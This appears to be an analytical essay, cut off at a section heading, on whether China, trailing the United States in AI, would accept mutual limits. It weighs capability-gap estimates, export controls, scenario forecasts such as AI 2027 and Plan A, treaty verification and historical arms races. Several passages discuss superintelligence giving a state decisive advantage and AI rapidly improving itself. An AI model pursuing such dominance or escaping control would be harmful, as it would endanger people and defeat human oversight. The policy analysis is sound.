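# Whether the state trailing in AI capability is more willing to accept mutual limits

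## The question and the present gap between the United States and China

Rival states sometimes agree to restrict a weapon or technology, usually when one of them is ahead. Does being behind make a state more willing to accept limits that bind both sides? This question arises in bargaining theory and the history of arms treaties, and it now matters for artificial intelligence, where the United States leads and China follows. Many scenarios and policy papers assume the answer is yes, because a China short of computing power would want a deal that stops the gap from growing. The reverse is as easy to assume, because a deal that a country signs while it is behind may keep it behind.

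The leading state is the one ahead in the capability that a limit would cover, and the trailing state is the one behind. A mutual limit restricts both, whether or not it restricts them equally. In arms control, rivals agree on such limits while remaining rivals. Parity is rough equality in the capability at issue, as the states themselves judge it. Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping to a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such treaties might end, suggests that the signatories' incentives "may depend sensitively" on the size of the gap, and uses the point to argue about exit clauses.

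### What "willing" can mean

A government can propose talks, propose a limit, accept a limit or comply with one, and people call all four willingness. Proposing talks can gain a government time or standing, and commits it to very little. Proposing a limit commits it to more, because the terms are written down, but it can choose terms that it expects the other side to refuse. Accepting a limit means signing an agreement with specific numbers, and usually allowing foreign inspectors or some substitute for them. Compliance then has to last for years, through changes of government and changes in the balance that made the deal attractive.

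The prospects for compliance with an AI treaty are not obviously good. Finke assumes a treaty between the NATO states and China in which no party can switch off another's data centres, and concludes that the great powers would comply mainly out of concern for their reputations. Treaties also tend to allow withdrawal. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice.

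Evidence about one of these acts is therefore weak evidence about another. A Chinese call for dialogue on AI does little to show that Beijing would sign a cap on computing power, and if Beijing refused one cap, it might still accept a different one.

### Compute and export controls

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, attributes most past gains in capability to the use of more compute. Better algorithms can get more out of a given stock of chips, but researchers also need chips to run the experiments that find those algorithms. Anthropic competes with Chinese firms and wants tighter controls on them, so its estimates warrant some caution,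 though the importance of compute is widely accepted in the field.

Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, which makes compute an obvious thing for a treaty to limit. Finke gives the example of a cap on the compute used to train any one model. Such a cap would slow progress but not stop it, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms.

US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The United States can impose these controls because American companies design the best chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes them, TSMC, depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Before 2022, officials mostly aimed to stay a generation or two ahead, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). The Biden administration then set a fixed threshold of chip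 performance, lowered it over time, and said that it wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The second Trump administration loosened the rules. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best. In January 2026 it capped those sales at half the number sold in the United States, which could still mean two million chips.

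Controls on chipmaking machines have had a different purpose from some of the controls on chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, from mid-2025, distinguishes restrictions that hold back China's chip industry from those that Washington uses as bargaining counters. It notes that Trump officials described their earlier ban on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, as a bargaining counter only when they reversed it. By late November 2026, however, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Many of those companies had rented compute this way across Asia.

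Washington imposes the export controls without Beijing's consent, and they restrict only the buyer, China, so they are not a mutual limit. They bear on the question because they affect what China can expect if it signs no agreement.

### How far behind China's models are

Most estimates of the gap are in months. An evaluator scores a Chinese model, finds the first American model to reach that score, and counts the time between the two releases. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. On this index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September of that year, scores 145. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point difference equals seven to eight months of progress.

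The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compares models using a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimates the abilities from the models' results. It used the same method two months later in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The press has published other estimates. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports those of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports those of analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence.

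| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Leading Chinese and US models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
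| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October 2026 | Scores on the LiveBench test | 3%, against 9% in May |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 index points against 65 |

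Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported itself, but eight months behind on a suite that CAISI had fixed beforehand, which included tests that no developer could have seen. Easy tests also hide differences between models. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a university mathematics competition for high-school students, but they scored 44% and 78% respectively on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. The 3% gap on LiveBench (81.1 against 83.4) may partly reflect the same effect, and nobody can convert it into months without knowing how fast LiveBench scores have been rising.

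The date of a comparison matters nearly as much. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the rating firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the best American models on cyber tasks. In 41 attempts to build an exploit, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had slipped to ninth in the general ranking by mid-September.

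Several of these figures cover only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. China's best-known developers have released many of their models this way, so open-weight models are a convenient but imperfect stand-in for Chinese capability. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves. If so, figures based on open models would make China look further behind than it is.

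It is harder to establish whether the gap is widening than how large it is. CAISI's chart in May 2026 showed it widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the agency probably has a political agenda and that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly steady gap. CAISI later estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than for DeepSeek, and British estimates of the lag were falling, so the widening in the spring does not look like a lasting trend. The November figures again suggest a widening gap, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that put the Chinese models somewhat further behind. Tom's Hardware mentions a possible nine-month lag, which is conjecture about the effects that scarce chips and tighter security at American laboratories might have. On balance, China's models trailed by about half a year in late 2026, after most measures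 had shown them gaining from early 2025 to the summer of 2026.

### How far behind China is in compute

Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Both estimates are rough, and the difference between them does not establish that the ratio doubled in two years.

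The gap appears wider in new production. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. This comparison covers only one company in each country, so it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, which would widen the American lead, and the foreign chips that Chinese firms buy, smuggle or rent, which would narrow it. Huawei's output is also uncertain. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Rhodium Group attributes part of the uncertainty to Huawei's use of two little-known Chinese design firms to obtain chip parts from TSMC.

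That fourfold disagreement would complicate any treaty that fixed a ratio between national stocks of compute, since the two sides would first have to agree on how much each owns. It already complicates American policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed that Washington approve chip exports only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's.

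### Why months and ratios give opposite impressions

A six-month lag sounds like a much closer race than a 10 to 1 ratio in compute, but the ratio can widen a good deal before the lag grows much. If the compute behind the best models grows by a factor of g each year in both countries, the leading state has R times as much as the trailing one, and nothing else matters, then the trailing state reaches the leader's present level after ln R / ln g years. With g set at 4 as an illustration, a ratio of 10 to 1 means a lag of about 20 months, and doubling the ratio to 20 to 1 adds only six months.

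Chinese models trail by much less than 20 months, so other factors clearly matter. The AI Futures Project points to how companies divide up a country's chips. It estimates that Google, probably the largest American holder, had only about 15% of the world's advanced compute, and OpenAI between 5% and 10%. DeepSeek had barely 1%, but if Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's chips in a single project, it would have 10% of the world total, within reach of any one American rival.

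Ideas also spread because developers read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. A laboratory can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation. The Korea Times reports that US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation in September 2026. Several of the leading laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

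Chips last for years. DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia hardware imported before the United States tightened export controls in 2023, so a shortage of compute may take a long time to show up in model comparisons. If that is right, the gains of 2025 and early 2026 are a poor guide to what follows. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Large sales of H200s to China would tend to reduce that lead.

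Public evidence conflicts on whether Beijing expects the gap to narrow or widen. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, presented the 3% figure in October as the lowest on record. According to Anthropic, however, executives at leading Chinese laboratories have voiced concern that too little compute will leave them further behind. Beijing has reason to wait if it expects the gap to keep narrowing, but the executives' concern implies that the gap will grow unless something stops it.

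## The argument that a trailing China will seek a deal

If China's leaders share the executives' worry about compute, they have a reason to stop the race before the gap grows. Several widely read forecasts and policy papers assume the leaders would act on that reason, but differ on how far behind China would have to be, what it would sign, and whether it would keep its word.

### Two scenarios from one group

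*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI Futures Project, describes an AI race month by month. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read it, including US vice president JD Vance.

In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Its best developer, the fictional DeepCent, trails the fictional American leader, OpenBrain, by about six months. To make up for its shortage of chips, the Chinese leadership considers pooling the chips that Chinese companies own, stealing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of an American model, or moving against Taiwan, whose factories make the best chips. Nobody in Beijing proposes a treaty at this stage. The leadership begins with pooling, and almost half of the country's AI compute soon serves a single national project.

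AI 2027 describes a scenario in which Chinese spies steal a leading model in February 2027, but the theft does not give China more chips. By August its models are two months behind, and new American export restrictions make the gap more likely to grow. Some Chinese officials want a second theft, and others want action against Taiwan. China develops a "natural interest in an arms control treaty" only then, because it fears losing. Its approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere". Washington has considered what a treaty might contain, but it would rather extend its lead. When OpenBrain's American rivals see that they cannot keep up, they likewise lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain, but they fail because the president supports the company.

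The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, was less sure that fear of losing leads to diplomacy. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he imagined the United States on track to reach superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) three months before China. He thought China might give up or do something dramatic, such as attacking American data centres, and he treated a deal as the best case.

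The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known by its subtitle, Plan A, describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments reach a deal and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes American leaders make only good decisions, while every other government follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The group therefore had to explain why China would sign, and Alexander says it spent more time on this than on almost anything else.

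In the scenario, China has two motives for a deal. Its leaders share American worries that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and possibly endangering human survival. They are also losing, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Only the second motive depends on being behind. If the shared fear were strong enough, a China that was level or ahead would also sign, and the scenario would then be weak evidence about the effect of trailing.

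The two governments would maintain the tie by controlling chips. They would first take joint charge of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres, which the paper estimates would find 98.5% of them. The chips would then go into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Companies would keep training and selling models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries would raise together and by the same amount.

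Plan A also confines the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that both sides monitor, because equal models would not guarantee equal power. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start.

In both scenarios, China wants a treaty at least partly because it is losing. The outcomes differ because the American government rejects a treaty in one scenario and proposes it in the other. Neither scenario tests whether losing would make China want a treaty, since the same group wrote both governments' decisions.

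*AI 2027* also drew on wargames, in which people play governments and companies while a referee decides what follows from their moves. Such games could show whether people who play a trailing Beijing tend to offer a treaty. They would be weak evidence about Beijing itself if most of the players were Westerners, who would bring the same beliefs about China that need testing. Running the game more often would not correct an error that the players share. The team playing China is also more likely to offer limits if the referee has told it that the gap can only grow.

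Plan A does not claim that its deal is likely. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be in serious trouble within ten years. The 3% to 15% estimates cover American politics as well as Chinese, so they don't measure how likely China is to sign.

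### Bargaining from a lead

Other writers think that China will bargain once it has clearly lost the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that helped popularise the idea of an AI race with China. He argued that the United States and its allies should build a decisive lead, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on its own efforts. In his view, China would have little choice but to negotiate because it would know it could not win. The offer would also reduce the risk that a desperate China attacked.

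In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026), Chris McGuire gives policy advice based on a similar idea. McGuire led AI policy toward China at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that China will not accept meaningful limits while it believes it can catch up, and he thinks it still believes this now, when it is about eight months behind. He expects China to treat talks on AI safety as a way to get American technology.

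His evidence includes the two governments' only formal AI dialogue under Biden, held in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most serious shared risks, and the Chinese brought diplomats who complained about export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives much the same account and concludes that each side had expected a different conversation. The meeting is good evidence that China wanted more chips but weaker evidence that it would refuse a limit, because the Americans outlined shared risks without proposing a limit.

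McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's position. Washington could relax its export controls and let China catch up, wait for an AI crisis as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis, or tighten the controls as far as possible while holding talks only on safety. He prefers the third. He thinks Chinese leaders would probably welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on the United States if they saw a wide and rapidly growing gap and considered American AI a grave danger to their security. He also thinks they would comply with an agreement, because Washington could use its better models to detect and punish cheating.

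McGuire estimates that tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He does not say how large the lead would have to be before China started to bargain, though his estimate is sometimes taken as that threshold.

McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage, so it is unclear why the United States, with a two-year lead, would agree to restrain itself at all. *AI 2027* describes a scenario close to the policy he proposes. The United States tightens export controls, the gap looks likely to grow, and American AI begins to alarm Beijing. China asks for a treaty, but its hawks are also arguing for action against Taiwan, and Washington has lost interest in a deal. A fictional scenario is not evidence of what China would do, but McGuire still needs to explain why events would not go this way.

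### Signing in order to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree that being behind makes China want limits, and think Washington should refuse them for that reason. Their article appeared in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research institute. They say China trails in both leading models and the hardware to run them, and that an agreement would slow everyone else while China tried to speed up.

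They also expect China to cheat. American companies would mostly obey a treaty because American law would force them to, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers did not comply, so the treaty would in practice limit only the American side. They compare this with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

The article presents China's enthusiasm for a deal more confidently than its evidence justifies. It cites China's 2025 action plan for AI, which called for international cooperation on development and regulation, and China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. A government can support both without offering to accept any limit on AI. The article also argues that inspectors could not verify a limit, because the same model can draft both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. It discloses that Claude, Anthropic's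 AI model, wrote most of the section containing that argument. The claims about Beijing's motives come from an earlier section.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made a similar objection to Plan A, arguing that China could sign the treaty, run a secret project and come out ahead even if the project failed, because the treaty would have slowed America. The group estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario and concludes that it would not be worth trying. That estimate covers the risk of a Chinese victory but not the gain the reader thinks China would get from slowing America.

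If China wants a treaty so that it can cheat, stricter inspections should make it less interested, but if it wants the enforced tie that Alexander describes, it should insist on them, since a trailing state has the most to lose if the leader cheats. China's position on detailed verification would therefore be better evidence of its motives than its general support for cooperation is.

A different view holds that China will sign only once it has caught up with the United States or passed it. McGuire considers a similar idea, letting China catch up first, but rejects it because Washington would have to trust a newly powerful China to behave. The Carnegie Endowment discusses a related "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips.

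McGuire also gives one of the better arguments for the view he rejects. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A government that thinks this way would see a limit offered while it was behind as a trap, and a wider gap might make it more suspicious.

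### The argument in six premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument, but it needs roughly the following steps.

1. A lead in AI compounds until the leading state can dominate its rivals, an outcome that writers on the subject call decisive advantage.
2. China's leaders believe that this will happen.
3. They expect not to catch up if there is no agreement.
4. The limit on offer would leave China in a better position, relative to the United States, than the race would.
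5. They trust the limit to hold, including on the American side.
6. Their other options, which are racing, theft, sabotage and force, look worse.

If all six premises are true, China will seek the deal and accept it. A treaty would still need American consent. Plan A assumes the United States will agree, whereas in AI 2027 it does not.

| Premise | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* | McGuire | Dodge and Hochberg |
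|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The lead becomes decisive | Relies on it | Relies on it | Needs only a serious threat to security | Need only a large gain in national power |
| 2. China's leaders believe this | From mid-2026 in the story | Assumes it | Says they fear falling behind, but not yet enough | Say they know they are behind |
| 3. They expect not to catch up | Relies on it | Relies on it | Denies it for now | Do not need it |
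| 4. The limit helps China | Relies on it, with no terms given | Relies on it, through an equal ceiling | Denies it until the gap is wide | Rely on it, because only America would comply |
| 5. They trust the limit to hold | Leaves it open | Relies on joint audits | Stresses American power to punish China | Say American law would bind American firms |
| 6. Other options look worse | Leaves theft and force under discussion | Relies on it | Relies on tighter controls to make it true | Deny it, since China can sign and keep racing |

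If China will sign a deal only at parity, premise 4 is false for any limit offered while China is behind. Aschenbrenner's version of the argument relies heavily on premises 1 and 3, because in it China negotiates once it knows it cannot win.

#### Whether China believes the race is decisive

A lead in AI might compound because AI can help build better AI. *AI 2027* measures this effect with a multiplier on the speed of research into algorithms. At a multiplier of 25, a company makes 25 months of ordinary progress in one month. By August 2027 in the scenario, the American multiplier is 25 and the Chinese one is 10. A two-month lag at the American speed would equal 50 months of ordinary research, or a little over four years. The same two months would matter much less if AI did little to speed up research.

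Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Aschenbrenner among the writers who think the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the world. But they also report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent opponent, and that other analysts expect espionage to wipe out any advantage quickly.

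China's decision depends more on what its leaders believe than on which of these experts is right. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence. AI 2027 has China's leaders changing their minds in mid-2026, but by October this had apparently not happened, at least in public.

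A government that does not think an American lead in AI would be decisive has less reason to make concessions to protect itself from one. But if it also does not expect to build superintelligence soon, it gives up less by accepting a limit on it. China could therefore sign a modest agreement as easily out of indifference as out of fear of an American lead.

#### Whether it expects to catch up

McGuire and the AI Futures Project disagree about how China sees its chances of catching up. McGuire cites chip smuggling and distillation as signs of a campaign to close the gap. But a government that expected to stay behind would also have reason to smuggle chips and distill models, so this evidence does not settle what Beijing expects.

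The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* shows how much the answer depends on timing. The group expects compute to keep China behind through 2027 and 2028, when it thinks AI might begin to improve itself very quickly. If that happens only in the 2030s, it says, China will be "in a strong position" because its factories will have had time to improve. China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the export controls are weakly enforced, though strict enforcement could delay this until the late 2030s.

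A Chinese leader who expects AI to develop slowly therefore has good reason to wait, even while falling behind on current models. With the same lag in months and the same ratio of compute, a leader who expects superintelligence in two years has much less time to catch up.

Tighter export controls would make China less likely to catch up, which is why McGuire thinks they would lead it to negotiate. They would also give China more reason to believe that Washington intends to hold it back permanently, so the same policy could support the third premise while weakening the fifth.

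#### Which limit they have in mind

McGuire and Plan A disagree largely because they assume different terms. McGuire says that China would refuse measures that restrict "its ability to close the gap". Plan A proposes a common ceiling, under which a trailing China could keep improving until it caught up. China could consistently reject McGuire's kind of limit and accept Plan A's. Dodge and Hochberg consider a third case, in which Americans obey a restriction and China evades it.

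If the two countries capped how capable a model may be, the one with more chips would still have an advantage, because it could run more copies of a model that both were allowed to have. Whether China regarded such a deal as a tie would depend partly on how the two governments divided the chips.

#### Whether the deal would last

Alexander accepts that neither government would trust the other, and he wants an agreement that is safe even if both try to cheat. Under Plan A, an estimated 1.5% of chips would be missed. These could support a secret project, but by the plan's calculations it would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage. He also notes that arms agreements do not last for ever. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after disputes over Ukraine had led to its suspension. Plan A is therefore meant to finish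 its work within a decade or two. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes one of its safeguards, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which would help keep AI progress reversible.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. The deal pauses software progress from about 2030, but the world keeps building chips. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and ten-thousandfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, developers could restart their research with far more compute, and AI could improve itself much faster than it would have in 2030.

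For a trailing state, the risk depends on who owns those chips. If the United States still held most of them when a deal collapsed, China would re-enter the race against an opponent that could move much faster than before. China would therefore have to give considerable weight to the paper's 48% estimate of collapse or serious trouble, because a deal that improved its position for ten years could still leave it worse off overall if it then ended.

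Dodge and Hochberg would reply that China has less to fear than the United States, because American courts would hold American companies to the treaty. But the courts could do this only while the treaty was in force, and a president could withdraw from it without China's consent.

#### Whether other options look worse

In AI 2027, China pools its AI resources and steals an American model before it asks for a treaty. Both steps help, but they don't close the gap. Stolen weights are less useful to a country without enough chips to run them and conduct experiments. Even with the stolen model, DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, advances at about half the pace of OpenBrain, its American rival.

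Whether China would use force is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centres that appear harmless. They think the risk would rise if a government could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. By then China might also have given up hope of catching up, which is when Aschenbrenner and McGuire expect it to negotiate. Waiting for China to lose hope would therefore strengthen its reasons to attack as well as its reasons to negotiate.

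China could pursue more than one course at once. In *AI 2027*, Chinese diplomats approach the Americans about a treaty in the same month that officials in Beijing debate another theft.

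## Limits that preserve a gap and limits that remove it

*AI 2027* does not specify the terms of the treaty that Beijing wants. Some treaties would have kept China two months behind for as long as they lasted, others would have let it catch up, and a few would have reduced US capability toward China's level.

### Five kinds of limit

A freeze holds each side at its current level. If the leading state has eight times the trailing state's compute when the freeze starts, it still has eight times as much when the freeze ends. A freeze favours whichever side would otherwise have lost ground, which can be either one.

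An equal ceiling sets the same maximum for both states. The leader stops at that level while the trailing state keeps advancing until it reaches the same level, so the gap closes if the agreement lasts long enough.

A ratio limit sets the two sides' maximums in a fixed proportion, as the Washington Naval Treaty did for battleships in 1922. Suppose the leader may own L units of compute and the trailing state may own cL. When the two states negotiate c, they are deciding how much of the gap to keep. If c is 1, the limit is an equal ceiling. If L is the leader's present level and c is the present proportion, the limit is a freeze.

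Two states can also ban something that neither of them has. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would do this for superintelligence, because they think building it too soon could plausibly lead to human extinction. On its own, such a ban does not change the current gap in capability, but it favours the trailing state to the extent that the leader would otherwise have developed the banned technology first.

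The last kind of limit is a cut that falls mainly on the leader. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an American company has AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China, afraid of what comes next, threatens war. Washington agrees to slow down and China verifies that it does, so most of the monitoring takes place in the United States. China might also get the previous generation of American models. China gets these terms by threatening war, which is different from being willing to accept limits on itself. The treaty that Dodge and Hochberg fear, with equal terms that only Americans obey, would also fall mainly on the United States.

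### A worked example

Suppose the leading state has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year, while the trailing state has 12. The ratio is 8.3 to 1, slightly below the lowest estimate that Phillips-Robins and Tan give for the United States and China. The growth rates are invented.

Let R be the starting ratio of the leader's capability to the trailing state's, and let g and h be their respective yearly growth factors. If both sides race, the ratio after t years is R(g/h)ᵗ, and the trailing state draws level after ln R / ln(h/g) years, provided that h is larger than g. An equal ceiling at the leader's present level stops the leader's growth. The trailing state then draws level after ln R / ln h years, provided that h is larger than 1, even if h is smaller than g.

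| Arrangement | Trailing state grows 2.5 times a year | Trailing state grows 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Parity in about 9.5 years | Ratio widens from 8.3 to about 16 in three years, with no parity |
| Freeze | Ratio stays at 8.3 | Ratio stays at 8.3 |
| Ratio limit of 100 to 60 | Ratio falls to 1.7 in about 1.8 years and stays there | Ratio falls to 1.7 in about 3.4 years and stays there |
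| Equal ceiling of 100 | Parity in about 2.3 years | Parity in about 4.5 years |
| Leader cuts to 50, the new ceiling for both | Parity in about 1.6 years | Parity in about 3 years |

The faster-growing state should refuse the freeze, which would hold the ratio at 8.3, because three years of racing would bring it down to 4.3. The slower-growing state should welcome the same freeze, because the ratio would otherwise double. A freeze therefore appeals to a trailing state only when the gap is widening, while an equal ceiling appeals in both cases. Beijing's answer to a proposed freeze would thus reveal a good deal about whether it expects to catch up, much more than its answer to an equal ceiling would.

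Friedman argues that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment, but that the features of Plan A that should attract China, such as time to catch up and access to algorithms, are the ones Washington is least likely to grant.

The example depends on measuring the gap as a ratio. If the gap is measured as a difference, it starts at 88 units and reaches about 612 after three years of racing, even when the trailing state grows 2.5-fold a year. The difference keeps growing for about eight years before it shrinks. A government that counted the chips it lacked might therefore accept a freeze that a government watching the ratio would reject.

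The claim about equal ceilings also depends on the trailing state being satisfied with parity. A trailing state whose compute grows 2.5-fold each year would overtake the leader in the tenth year of a race and have more than three times the leader's compute by the fifteenth. Under an equal ceiling, it would reach parity seven years sooner but give up that later lead.

In AI, parity under an equal ceiling could take longer than the lag suggests, because the trailing state makes part of its progress by learning from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower that advances each month through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which closes a fraction δ (about 0.106) of the remaining capability gap. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, so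 it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. The mechanism is plausible, but the 81% doesn't measure how much China depends on American work, because Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them.

### Relative and absolute strength

All of this assumes that the trailing state wants to do well relative to its rival, but it may only want enough for its own needs. The political scientist Samuel Huntington drew this distinction in *Arms Races* (1958), a study of arms races since 1840. A state can set its forces at the level it thinks it needs regardless of what others have, or it can set them in proportion to a rival's forces. Huntington gives Britain as an example of both, because it sized its battleship fleet against other navies but claimed an absolute need for cruisers to serve its empire. He points out that if every state had only absolute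 goals, there would be no arms races.

A state with an absolute goal cares only about its own maximum. Suppose the trailing state in the example needs 60 units. A ratio limit of 100 to 60 is then as good for it as an equal ceiling of 100, and a freeze at 12 is useless, even if the gap is widening. If it needs only 10 units, it can accept any limit in the table. It would then be the easiest partner, but because of its modest needs rather than because it is behind.

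Huntington thought a state that claimed an absolute goal was usually hiding from its rivals how much superiority it wanted, or hiding from itself that it had to compete. His example is Germany, which expanded its army in 1893, considered itself invulnerable on land, turned to building a navy, and discovered in 1911 that its army had fallen behind. So a statement from Beijing that it wants only sufficient AI, and not to match America's, would be weak evidence of its aims.

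Huntington also found that when one side is pulling ahead, the stronger side is as likely to propose limits as the weaker. The stronger side tends to press its rival to accept the existing ratio as permanent and, if that fails, to suggest a "holiday" during which nobody builds. Churchill repeatedly offered Germany a holiday in naval construction between 1912 and 1914, but the Germans saw no advantage in it. The weaker side tends to ask for parity, or for both sides to cut down to a common low level. If Huntington is right, being behind affects which limit a state proposes more than whether it proposes one.

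Huntington writes that the weaker side "inevitably" takes this position, but nearly all his examples are of stronger states, so his evidence is weaker than that word suggests. One example is also less simple than he makes it look. In 1899 Russia, which had the largest army in Europe, proposed that nobody increase military budgets for five years. This looks like a leader proposing a pause that would preserve its advantage. Yet Huntington says elsewhere in the essay that the tsar called the conference largely because Russian finances were in trouble. Russia was ahead in soldiers but worried about paying for the race, and a freeze should appeal to a leader in that situation.

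Huntington also distinguishes races in quantity from races in quality. The side with more resources usually gains a large and lasting lead when both build more of the same weapon, but each new type of weapon brings the two sides back close to level. In 1908 Britain had 63 battleships of the older type to Germany's 26, but in the new Dreadnought class it had authorised only 12 to Germany's 9. The weaker side's advantage may not last. France led Britain in ironclad warships for several years after 1860, but by 1866 Britain had 19 to France's 13.

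By this reasoning, a trailing state should prefer limits that restrict quantity but not quality. In AI, chips are the obvious quantity, and algorithms are the closest equivalent to quality.

### Limits that are hard to classify

#### A compute cap that leaves algorithms free

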